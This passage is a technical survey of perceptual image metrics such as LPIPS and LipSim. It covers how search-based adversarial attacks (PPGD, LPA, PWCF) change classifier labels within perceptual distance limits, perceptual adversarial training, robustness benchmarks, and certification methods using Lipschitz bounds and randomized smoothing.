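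For example, suppose an activation is 10 for one image and 12 after rotation, and 2 for another image and 4 after rotation. The variance within each image is 2 and the variance between images is 32, so the ratio is 2/32, or about 0.06. Another activation might also rise by 2 but range only from 10 to 13 over all the images and rotations, which would give a much higher ratio. LPIPS does not compare a change with how much the activation normally varies. Unlike LPIPS, the ratio also uses raw activations, so it is affected by changes in the length of the activation vector.

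Dilution remains because Quiroga and colleagues average the variances over positions before dividing. They considered using the minimum or maximum instead, but most positions in a channel are inactive, so the minimum would greatly understate the variance and the maximum could overstate it.

The ratio was tested on small convolutional networks with CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Networks trained on a wider range of rotations, enlargements or shifts had lower ratios, as they should, mostly in the fully connected layers. An older measure based on how often units fire did not show this. With 24 images and 24 edits, the ratio was within 10.6 per cent of its value with 2,304 of each.

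The ratios were stable when the team retrained a network from different random weights. This is consistent with the low shared invariance that Nanda and colleagues found, because two networks can be equally insensitive to rotation but differ in which other changes they are insensitive to. The ratio is an average over images, so a network with a low ratio can still respond strongly to a particular photograph.

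### Embedding stability in vision foundation models

Vision foundation models turn an image into one embedding that many other programs can use. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far nine common edits move the embeddings of six CLIP and DINO v2 models. The edits include JPEG compression, brightness changes and several kinds of blur, and some are strong enough to see easily.

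For each photograph and edit, DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings at several edit strengths, including the unedited original. It is 0 if the embedding never moves and at most 1. Comparing only the two embeddings farthest apart can miss some of the spread. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a DivergenceRadius of 1, but score 0.75 on the team's cosine-based measure, which uses only the farthest pair.

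These embeddings have length 1, so DivergenceRadius, like LPIPS, does not measure the original length. That length does not matter to a program that receives only the unit-length embedding, so the margin calculation needs no separate term for it. If the radius is R, every edited embedding at the strengths tested lies within 2R of the original, and a linear score with weight norm ‖w‖ can change by at most 2R‖w‖.

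CLIP can label a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of the labels' descriptions. If two descriptions have a cosine of 0.8, the difference between their embeddings has a norm of 0.63. For one large CLIP model, the average radius for JPEG compression of ImageNet photographs was 0.084. For a photograph with that radius, the lead of one label over the other could change by at most 0.63 times twice the radius, or 0.63 × 0.168 = 0.11.

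The radius depends on the model and the edit. A DINO v2 model of the same design and size had an average radius of 0.038 for JPEG compression, less than half of CLIP's. For defocus blur, its average was 0.146, compared with 0.108 for CLIP. A model that is stable under one edit may therefore be unstable under another. An LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet would not show which model was in use.

Liu and colleagues also found that average accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew, and a line fitted to half of the photographs predicted the accuracy on the other half well. The radius was less exact at ranking edits by how much they lowered accuracy. Defocus blur gave CLIP its largest average radius on ImageNet and lowered its accuracy from 68.4 to 60.1 per cent, but glass blur, with a smaller radius, lowered it to 59.0.

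## Testing the claim by search and training for it

A few common edits are a tiny sample of the changes that fit within a distance limit. A stricter test is to search all of those changes for one that alters the classifier's answer. Laidlaw and colleagues built two such searches, and both found images at small distances that changed the answer, even when the team had trained the classifier to resist them.

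### The search problem

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the changes people cannot see with all changes within an LPIPS limit, and call this the neural perceptual threat model.

Let zᵢ(x′) be the classifier's score for label i on the altered image x′, and let y be the correct label. The search tries to raise the margin loss, which is the best wrong score minus the correct one:

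L(x′) = max zᵢ(x′) − z_y(x′), over all labels i other than y

If the scores are 5 for "cat", which is correct, 3 for "dog" and 1 for "bird", the loss is −2. A loss above zero means that the classifier gives a wrong label. The full problem is

maximise L(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is the root-form distance. In a self-bounded search the classifier supplies d, and in an externally bounded one AlexNet does. Both networks stay fixed throughout.

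### Perceptual projected gradient descent

Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) repeatedly takes the step that raises the loss most for its size, then brings the image back within the limit if it has gone past it. Both operations are easy with pixel norms. The best L2 step follows the gradient of the loss, the best L-infinity step moves every colour value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss, and a simple formula brings the image back within the limit.

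With LPIPS, the size of a step depends on how the measuring network responds to it. PPGD uses a straight-line approximation. A small change δ moves the list of normalised activations φ by about Jδ, where J is the table of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixels. If g is the gradient of the loss and η is the allowed step size, the problem becomes

maximise g·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

and the solution points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

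This direction can be very different from the gradient. Suppose an image has two pixels, the loss rises equally fast with each, and ‖Jδ‖² = 100δ₁² + 0.01δ₂². With η = 0.01, a step along the gradient changes both pixels by 0.001 and raises the loss by 0.002. The best step barely changes the first pixel, changes the second by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.1, fifty times as much. PPGD thus favours changes that barely alter the measuring network's activations.

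For a colour image 224 pixels square, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, so inverting it is impractical. PPGD uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves JᵀJδ = g using only products of the form JᵀJv. The program estimates Jv by moving the image slightly along v and measuring how φ changes. It then multiplies the result by Jᵀ with one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that produces gradients. It stops after five rounds, so the step is approximate.

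Bringing an altered image back within the LPIPS limit is also harder, because the set of images within the limit has an irregular shape. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two methods. Bisection blends the altered image with the original and halves the range of possible blends ten times to find one whose distance matches the limit. Newton's method uses the slope of the distance to look for a nearby image within the limit, and usually needs two or three steps. Neither method is certain to find the nearest image within the limit.

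### The Lagrangian attack

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the limit with a penalty for exceeding it:

maximise L(x′) − λ max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero within the limit and otherwise equals λ times the excess distance. If the limit is 0.5 and the distance is 0.8, the penalty is 0.003 when λ is 0.01 and 30 when λ is 100. A small λ lets the search reach a wrong label before it reduces the distance. LPA starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten after each run that ends outside the limit, for up to five runs. If the image is still outside, the program projects it back to within the limit. Carlini and Wagner had used a similar penalty with pixel norms.

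The gradient gives LPA a direction, but not the LPIPS distance that a step of a given pixel length will cover. The program therefore takes a trial step and measures that distance. If a trial step of 0.1 covers an LPIPS distance of 0.02 and the search needs to cover 0.05, the program takes a step of 0.25. This works only to the extent that LPIPS distance grows in proportion to step length.

With 40 steps per run, a self-bounded LPA attack needs 412 forward passes through the network. PPGD with bisection needs 760 and is usually the weaker attack.

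### What the searches found

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to resist such changes and then attacked it. The model labelled 72.6 per cent of unaltered ImageNet-100 photographs correctly, and the table shows its accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Measuring network and limit | With bisection | With Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | Self-bounded, 0.25 | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| LPA | Self-bounded, 0.25 | 39.6% | 53.8% |
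| PPGD | AlexNet, 0.5 | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | AlexNet, 0.5 | 4.2% | 2.4% |

Even in the self-bounded case, which gives the best grounds for inferring an unchanged output, LPA changed the label on about 45 per cent of the photographs the network had classified correctly, reducing accuracy to 39.6 per cent. Each of those images disproves the rule that a distance below 0.25 guarantees the same label.

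Accuracy fell to 2.4 per cent when changes were limited to an AlexNet distance of 0.5. Much of the difference probably arises because an external network can be insensitive to changes that affect the classifier, though the two limits are only roughly equivalent. The choice of distance during training does not explain the difference, since a second ResNet-50, trained against AlexNet-bounded changes, was only 1.6 per cent accurate under the same attack. Viewers noticed 27 per cent of LPA's changes at this limit, so most of the changes that fooled the classifier would probably have gone unnoticed.

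The method used to project images back within the limit also affects the measured accuracy. Self-bounded LPA reduced accuracy to 39.6 per cent with bisection, but only to 53.8 per cent with Newton's method. Testing with Newton's method alone would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness by 14 points. Newton's method worked better against AlexNet limits, so a tester has to try both.

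### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) puts the search inside the training loop. For each photograph, a program looks for the change within the LPIPS limit that raises the classifier's loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered copy. In symbols, with θ for the weights, training tries to solve

minimise over θ the average of [max ℓ(x′, y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε]

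where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

LPA is too slow to run on every photograph at every pass, so PAT uses a shorter version called Fast-LPA. It makes a single run of ten steps, raising λ from 1 to 10, and skips the final projection, so some of its images exceed the limit. This makes it unsuitable for testing, but it can still be used for training. On ImageNet-100, training took about five days on four graphics cards.

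Laidlaw and colleagues tested the trained network against the five kinds of change from their viewer study, none of which they had used in training. A photograph counts towards union accuracy only if the network labels it correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Unaltered photographs | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | Small movements (StAdv) | Union of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
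| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity changes | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Against L2 changes | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% |

Self-bounded PAT does slightly worse than L2 training against L2 changes, and about ten points worse than L-infinity training against L-infinity changes, but no attack in the set defeats it completely. On unaltered photographs, it is 16.5 points less accurate than ordinary training. AlexNet-bounded PAT loses less accuracy on these photographs. Compared with L2 training, it doubles the union accuracy and is no less accurate on unaltered photographs.

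Part of the benefit comes from training on larger changes. On CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT reached 21.9 per cent accuracy against the union of four attacks. Adding a projection step, so that the training images respected the limit of 0.5, reduced this to 5.8 per cent. Letting the images exceed the limit but lowering it to 0.4 gave 4.9 per cent. PAT also beat networks trained specifically against small movements, by 64.5 to 53.9 per cent, but doubling the size of the movements used to train those networks raised their score to 76.1 per cent.

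### Why the self-bounded distance shifts during training

In self-bounded PAT, the network being trained is also used to measure the distance, so every update to its weights changes φ. Suppose that changing one pixel by s gives a distance of 10s. A limit of ε = 0.5 then allows changes of up to 0.05. If an update makes the normalised activations twice as sensitive to that pixel, the distance becomes 20s and the same limit allows only 0.025, so the network trains against smaller changes. An update can also make the activations less sensitive, which allows larger changes. An external AlexNet avoids this problem because its weights stay fixed.

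The distance can be used from the start of training because even an untrained network matches viewers' answers better than L2 does. But the same limit can make training harder with one network than with another. On CIFAR-10, the average test change was 76 per cent beyond the training limit for self-bounded PAT and 13 per cent beyond it for AlexNet-bounded PAT, which had a limit of 1.0. This helps explain why the AlexNet version had the higher union accuracy, 27.8 per cent. With a limit of 0.7, its union accuracy fell to 16.7 per cent.

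### Stronger searches

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an AlexNet-bounded PAT network with a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. Their method, PWCF, combines the limits on individual colour values, which must stay between 0 and 1, into one measure of violation, because the solver slows down badly with hundreds of thousands of separate constraints. It also caps the loss at 0.01, since any positive value already means the attack has succeeded. It decides when to stop by checking whether the image respects the limit and whether a small move could still improve the result, rather than by counting steps.

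The table gives results on the ImageNet-100 validation set for attacks limited to an AlexNet distance of 0.5. An attack succeeds only if its image stays within that limit.

| Attack | Success with margin loss | Success with cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 38.5% | 25.5% |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 3.5% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| PWCF | 100% | 93.6% |

With the margin loss, 41.6 per cent of Fast-LPA's images exceeded the limit, which confirms that it is unsuitable for testing. PPGD did much worse here than in the original study, where it reduced a similar network's accuracy to 31.1 per cent, so its settings evidently matter a lot.

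Liang and colleagues also looked for the smallest distance at which the label changes, called the robustness radius. For all 85 photographs they tried, PWCF found a radius far below 0.5. They conclude that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable limit. It is too large for comparing networks if every network scores zero, but only tests with viewers can establish whether people would notice a change of that size. The radius is more informative than accuracy at one limit because it shows which photographs are easiest to attack.

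### Benchmarks of unforeseen changes

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended networks on CIFAR-10 with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. For every attack, they divided a network's accuracy by that of a smaller network trained specifically against that attack, and multiplied by 100. A network's worst-case score is the lowest of its 180 results.

PAT came second in the worst case with a score of 3.04. The leader, with 3.30, was a related method developed by three of the benchmark's researchers, which adds a regularisation penalty to the same kind of training. Every defence did worse against its worst attack than guessing among ten labels, which gives 10 per cent accuracy. If the specialised network had 50 per cent accuracy, for example, PAT's score would mean 1.5 per cent. The ranking may favour PAT, because the benchmark includes PPGD and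 LPA, which networks trained on pixel norms almost never withstand.

PAT ranked sixth on average across the attacks and first of the 16 methods against small movements. The method with the highest average score, 67.76, labelled 88.9 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 71.6 per cent for PAT. Adding a million synthetic training images raised PAT's average score but not its worst-case score, and training for longer raised the average but lowered the worst case. Smaller networks generally did better than larger ones.

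*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) covers a wider range of changes, including snow, wood-grain patterns and coloured polygons laid over the picture. Many are plainly visible but leave the subject recognisable, so the benchmark tests more than imperceptible changes. Average accuracy over eight attacks was 1.6 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50, 10.0 per cent for one trained against L-infinity changes and 13.9 per cent for one trained against L2 changes. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same order. A large DINOv2 model scored highest, at 27.7 per cent, so a bigger network with broader training can also improve resistance to unfamiliar changes.

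### Threat models in 2025 and 2026

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) argues that no single L-infinity limit can be right. It considers changes to a photograph of a rose hip that all have the same L-infinity norm. One is harmless, while another makes "rose hip" the wrong answer. Any limit that includes the first also includes the second, and so requires the classifier to label the second image wrongly. The paper proposes a measure, PD threat, that can give different values to changes of the same norm. It does not adopt LPIPS, partly because attacks can fool every neural distance.

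Other recent work keeps a pixel limit and uses LPIPS as a secondary measure. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes DAASH, a framework that combines several pixel-norm attacks with a measure such as SSIM or LPIPS and produces less conspicuous changes. A low LPIPS value is weaker evidence that a change is imperceptible if the attack used LPIPS. Shirian and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the L1 norm during the search and computing LPIPS only afterwards.

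### Why a failed search is not a certificate

Finding a label-changing image within the limit proves that one exists, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out, because the search may not have tried the right image. In tests by Liang and colleagues, PPGD failed on 61.5 per cent of photographs, and PWCF then found a label-changing image within the same limit for every one of them.

A search can fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier's strength. It may run out of steps, use a poor approximation, or get stuck at an image that no small move improves, even though a better one lies further away. PWCF's stopping test detects the first problem but cannot rule out the last. Using several searches helps. For L2 changes to the same PAT network, the standard APGD attack left 40.9 per cent accuracy, PWCF left 40.6, and the two together left 40.5. This close agreement makes a large undiscovered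 weakness less likely but does not prove there is none.

The highest loss that a search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, but a certificate requires an upper bound. Suppose the highest margin loss found for a photograph is −0.4. If a calculation shows that no change within the limit can raise the loss above −0.1, the label is safe. If it shows only that the loss cannot exceed 0.9, the label may or may not be safe. Accuracy under attack therefore overestimates a classifier's true robustness, while the share of photographs with a certificate underestimates it.

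## Proving a bound for every change in a set

A certificate for a perceptual metric has to cover every change in a set, including those that no search has tried. Researchers have certified a few metrics designed for the purpose. Ordinary LPIPS does not allow a useful certificate, because normalising the activations can magnify a tiny difference without limit.

### The set, the property and the proof

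The property to prove might be that a classifier's label stays the same, or that a metric's distance stays below 0.1, for every change with an L2 norm of at most 0.5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from certification. In verification, the user chooses the set of changes and a program tries to prove the property. In certification, the program returns the size of a set for which the property holds. Complete verification of a network with ReLU units is NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow as the network grows.

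A Lipschitz constant gives a much cheaper proof. Suppose a classifier turns any L2 difference between two images into a difference between their lists of scores that is at most L times as large. If the top label leads the next one by M, the label cannot change as long as the L2 norm of the change is below

M / (√2 L)

The factor of √2 appears because one score can fall while the other rises. With M = 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.71.

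Finding a small enough L is difficult. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that each magnify differences by at most 3 have a combined limit of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The network's actual magnification may be far lower, but a proof that uses this limit gives a tiny radius. If every layer has a constant of 1, the product is also 1. For one small photograph, Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56, whose top label leads by 10.2, with a network made of such layers. The ResNet loses its lead within an L2 distance of about 0.07, while the other network has a certified radius of about 0.24. A large lead is therefore not evidence of stability unless the Lipschitz constant is known.

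### Why LPIPS has no useful Lipschitz constant

Normalisation magnifies changes to weak activations. When activations change from (t, 0) to (0, t), it multiplies the difference by 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches zero, so no finite constant bounds the factor in every case. Adding 10⁻¹⁰ to the divisor, as torch-fidelity does, limits the factor to 10¹⁰, which is too large to be useful. The unweighted root form also has a fixed maximum of √10 for AlexNet, but this applies to any two images, so it gives no tighter bound for small changes.

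A minimum length for the activations would solve the problem. If two lists a and b both have length at least r, then

‖â − b̂‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖ / r

Suppose a layer with H × W positions magnifies pixel differences by at most K before normalisation, and the activations at every position have length at least r. For an image change δ, the layer then adds at most K‖δ‖/(r√(HW)) to the root-form distance. With K = 5, r = 0.5 and 55 × 55 positions, the bound is 0.18 times the L2 norm of the change.

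In AlexNet and VGG-16, the list of activations at a position has no minimum length above zero, since ReLU can set every channel to zero. A proof for a single photograph can start from the lengths measured in that photograph, but it also has to show that no change in the set shortens them too much. If a list has length 5 and the change moves it by at most 1, the altered list has length at least 4 and the normalised difference is at most 1/4. If the list has length 0.5, a change of the same size could shrink it to zero or turn it by 90 degrees, the largest angle possible after ReLU. The proof then has to assume the largest possible difference at that position.

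Transformers, the type of network behind DreamSim, have a similar weakness. Their layer normalisation divides by the spread of a list of activations, and Brau and colleagues note that its magnification also grows without limit as the spread approaches zero. Attention, which lets one part of the image influence another, has no finite Lipschitz constant either, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input.

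### How LipSim limits the distance

Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore built LipSim using only layers that cannot magnify differences. They trained it to imitate DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet photographs, then trained it further on NIGHTS, DreamSim's forced-choice data.

Each layer works like folding a sheet of paper, which can bring two points closer together but never push them apart. For a layer with a single unit, weights w and bias b, the formula is

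φ(x) = x − 2w × max(0, w·x + b) / ‖w‖²

Inputs on one side of the fold don't move, and those on the other side are mirrored across it. With w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the point (3, 2) moves to (−3, 2) and the point (−1, 2) doesn't move, so the distance between them falls from 4 to 2. The distance between two points on the same side doesn't change. In a layer with many units, each unit has a larger divisor to account for overlap between the units' weights, so the layer as a whole still cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

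LipSim has 20 convolutional and 7 linear layers of this kind. It then adds a constant list to the output to increase its length, and projects the result onto the unit ball by shortening any list longer than 1 to length 1. The list (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), as it would in LPIPS, but (0.01, 0) stays unchanged, whereas LPIPS would stretch it to (1, 0). This projection never increases the distance between two lists. Because the proof needs embeddings of length exactly 1, LipSim abstains if the length before projection is below 1. This never happened with the NIGHTS images.

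Let u, u′ and v be the embeddings of the image x, its altered copy x + δ and another image z. LipSim's distance is one minus the cosine, d(x, z) = 1 − u·v. The proof that it is stable takes one line:

|d(x + δ, z) − d(x, z)| = |(u′ − u)·v| ≤ ‖u′ − u‖ × ‖v‖ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because v has length 1 and the network cannot magnify the change. A change with an L2 norm of 0.1 can therefore alter the distance to any other image by at most 0.1.

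The distance between an image and its altered copy has an even tighter limit. For lists with an L2 norm of 1, 1 − u·u′ equals ½‖u − u′‖², so this distance is at most ½‖δ‖². When δ has an L2 norm of 1.0, the distance cannot exceed 0.5. When Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for the worst changes of that size, LipSim's distances stayed close to zero, while DreamSim's average rose to about 0.6.

Both limits assume that the altered image's embedding also has length at least 1 before projection, but the published check covers only the unaltered data. A user can close this gap by measuring the length m of the original image's embedding before projection. A change with norm s cannot reduce this length below m − s, so the limits hold for every change with norm up to m − 1.

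### The certified radius

In a forced choice, LipSim picks whichever of two alternatives is closer to the original. The margin M is the difference between the two distances. If v₁ is the embedding of the closer alternative and v₀ that of the other, then M = u·(v₁ − v₀). After a change δ to the original, the margin is

u′·(v₁ − v₀) = M + (u′ − u)·(v₁ − v₀) ≥ M − ‖δ‖₂ × ‖v₁ − v₀‖

The choice cannot reverse while the right-hand side stays above zero, so the certified radius is

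R = M / ‖v₁ − v₀‖

For example, a margin of 0.3 and a distance of 0.8 between the alternatives' embeddings give a radius of 0.375. Applying the earlier limit to each distance separately would give only 0.3/2 = 0.15, because that limit allows one distance to rise by the full amount while the other falls by as much. A single change to the original can do both only if the alternatives' embeddings point in opposite directions.

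In a 224-by-224 colour image, a change with an L2 norm of 0.375, spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values, moves each value by about a quarter of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. A saved file stores only whole levels, so a file within this radius can differ from the original by one level in at most about 9,100 colour values, or 6 per cent of them.

No LipSim radius can exceed 1, because u has length 1 and the margin is at most ‖v₁ − v₀‖. Changing every colour value by one level produces a change with norm 1.52. LipSim therefore cannot certify even that change, let alone a one-pixel shift, although viewers would see practically no difference.

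### What LipSim achieves

The certified score is the share of forced choices that LipSim gets right with a radius of at least the stated size. The table shows the effect of the target margin used in the second stage of training.

| Training margin | Unaltered images | Radius 36/255 (0.14) | Radius 72/255 (0.28) | Radius 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
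| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

DreamSim's agreement with people on unaltered images is 96.2 per cent, more than 13 points higher than that of the version with the best certificates. Aiming for a larger margin doubles the certified score at the largest radius and lowers the score on unaltered images by less than 3 points. Imitating OpenCLIP, one of DreamSim's three component networks, gives a slightly better certified score of 25.4 per cent at that radius, but a score of only 81.3 per cent on unaltered images.

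The certificates probably understate LipSim's stability by a wide margin. The version in the first row has a certified score of 11.2 per cent at a radius of 0.42. In a separate test, it still chose correctly 82.9 per cent of the time under a strong search with a slightly larger limit of 0.5. Croce and colleagues question whether LipSim is practical when it loses so much ordinary accuracy. Their own adversarially trained CLIP metrics score higher than LipSim both with and without an attack, but have no certificate.

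LipSim's guarantee also does not prevent misses. It only limits how far a small pixel change can raise the distance, which prevents some false alarms. A metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy the same inequality. LipSim compares only the final embeddings, so it cannot use earlier layers to detect a visible difference that the final embedding has lost.

### Center smoothing

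A network with no known Lipschitz constant can still have a certificate if random noise is used to smooth its outputs. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) does this for networks that output images or other complex objects. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added, then looks for the smallest ball that encloses at least half of the outputs and returns the ball's centre.

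The guarantee covers every altered input x′ within a chosen L2 distance of x. Let c be the centre for x and c′ the centre for x′. Suppose a ball of radius R around c holds more than half of the noisy outputs for every such x′. The smallest ball around c′ holds at least half of the outputs for x′ too, so the two balls must share some output y. The smallest ball's radius is at most R. By the triangle inequality,

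d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, c′) ≤ R + R = 2R

The program can find R without trying any altered inputs, because moving the centre of Gaussian noise changes the probability of any outcome by a limited amount. If the input moves by up to one standard deviation of the noise, a ball that holds about 87 per cent of the outputs for x must hold at least 55 per cent of those for x′. The 5 points above half allow for sampling error. Finding the exact centre is too slow, so the program uses the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit to 3R.

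The squared form of LPIPS breaks the triangle inequality, and the proof has to use a weaker rule:

d(a, c) ≤ 2 × (d(a, b) + d(b, c))

The proof gains an extra factor of 2 each time it adds two distances, which raises the limit from 3R to 10R. If R is 0.02, the certified distance is 0.2 instead of 0.06. Ghazanfari and colleagues call this bound excessively loose, but taking the square root of the distance would help very little. A squared distance of R would become √R and the limit would become 3√R, which is 9R when squared, so most of the apparent loss comes from working with squares.

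Kumar and Goldstein applied the method to BigGAN, a network that generates a picture from a list of 128 numbers. The certificate limits the LPIPS distance between the pictures that the smoothed generator produces from two nearby lists. It covers only the generator's stability, as measured by LPIPS, so it does not show that LPIPS itself is stable when someone alters a photograph. Each certificate took about three minutes to compute and holds with 99 per cent probability.

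*Robustness Certification for Structured Prediction with General Inputs via Safe Region Modeling* (Shao, Wang and Yan, 2023) addresses output spaces where the triangle inequality may not hold. As Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the method, it uses the same enclosing ball but classifies each output as inside or outside it, so the standard smoothing proof for classifiers applies directly. They consider the bound still loose and the sampling still computationally demanding.

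### Smoothing features instead of pixels

Adding noise to an image damages the details that a perceptual metric should measure. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds the noise to a network's features instead. It keeps the networks behind LPIPS, DISTS or DreamSim unchanged, reduces their output to 512 numbers between 0 and 1, and trains a small scorer to predict people's quality ratings. It then adds noise to those numbers 2,000 times and returns the median score. If a change to the image moves the features by no more than the standard deviation of the noise, the new median must lie between roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy scores from before the change, apart from sampling error.

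At a noise level of 0.5, the predictions' rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.89 over the three metrics. The best earlier method, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with another network, averaged 0.50. The comparison favours feature smoothing because a noise level of 0.5 in the features does not protect against the same pixel changes as 0.5 in the image.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the slope of the features stays the same near the original image. The method divides the noise level by the steepest slope at that image, and the result is the radius of pixel changes that the guarantee covers. Suppose a feature is the square of one pixel value, and the pixel is 0.1. The slope there is 0.2, so a noise level of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.5. But raising the pixel by 0.5 takes the feature from 0.01 to 0.36, a change of more than three times the permitted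 0.1. The method abstains when the slope is very small, which happened for 1.5 per cent of images. This removes the most extreme errors, but the radius is still an estimate.

Other recent work adds noise to the pixels. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) smooths scores that rate an image without comparing it to an original. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) covers perceptual hashes, short codes that platforms use to recognise copies of known pictures. It adds separate noise to the two pictures being compared, repeats the comparison many times and takes the majority answer. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, no image change within a certified radius can alter that answer.

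Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit have also improved since LipSim. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points at a radius of 1. Its network classifies images, but a network of this kind could in principle replace the one inside LipSim.

A certificate based on a correct theorem can still be wrong if the software computes the bound inaccurately. A common method for estimating how much a layer magnifies differences approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a program certified 98.4 per cent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that radius. Methods that approach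 the true value from above avoid this error.

### Brightness, rotation and camera movement

Many harmless edits are far too large for an L2 certificate. Brightening a 224-pixel-square image by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 can produce a change with an L2 norm of up to 155, while LipSim's maximum radius is 1. *TSS* (2020) therefore certifies a range of settings for the edit, such as angles or brightness levels.

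The program varies the setting at random, classifies every version and takes a vote. Suppose it draws brightness shifts from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the winning label gets at least 95 per cent of the votes. The smoothing formula then certifies every shift up to 0.3 × 1.645 = 0.49 in either direction. The proof works because a shift of 0.1 followed by one of 0.2 is the same as a shift of 0.3, provided that no value is cut off at black or white. Rotations combine only approximately, because each turn requires estimating colours between the old pixel positions. Turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30, and the proof has to allow for that error.

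*General Lipschitz* (2023) reports correctly labelling and certifying 69 per cent of its test images for brightness shifts of up to 0.4, one percentage point more than *TSS*. The gap was much larger for brightness shifts of up to 0.2 combined with movements of up to 56 pixels along each axis, where *General Lipschitz* reached 46 per cent and *TSS* reached 2 per cent.

Other methods prove a bound without sampling. Brightness and contrast are the easiest case, because each pixel value p becomes ψp + φ, where ψ sets the contrast and φ the brightness. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), the earlier Semantify-NN method builds such settings into the network as extra inputs, so existing tools for norm limits can handle them. *GSmooth* (2022) describes the early deterministic methods as unsatisfactory on realistic data.

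*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a moving camera that views a flat object such as a road sign. As the camera turns through 10 degrees, each pixel's value follows a curve, which may go from black to white to grey. The program encloses this curve between straight-line segments. To ensure that the curve stays between them at angles it has not sampled, the program uses a limit on how fast the pixel can change. If a pixel has the value 0.3 at both ends of a one-degree interval and can change by at most 0.2 per degree, it cannot exceed 0.4 in between. A verifier then checks the network's output for every image whose pixel values lie between the segments. No camera position would produce some of these images, so a failed proof does not show that the network has a weakness.

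These methods certify a classifier's label, and none of them limits a perceptual distance over the same range of edits.

### Visible changes inside a certified set

Each of these proofs establishes a property of a network's output for every change in a set that the researchers defined with a pixel norm or a range of settings. None of them shows that people do not see the changes. For example, a label can be certified under a brightness shift of 0.4, which is 102 levels out of 255 and which anyone would notice.

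Even a small radius can allow visible changes. The radius of 0.375 in the earlier example allows all three colour values of a single pixel to change by 55 levels each, which could appear as a dot on a plain background. LipSim's certificate would still be valid, because it only guarantees which of the two alternatives LipSim rates as closer.

Defining the set by an LPIPS limit would not solve the problem, because the set would still contain the visible changes that LPIPS misses.
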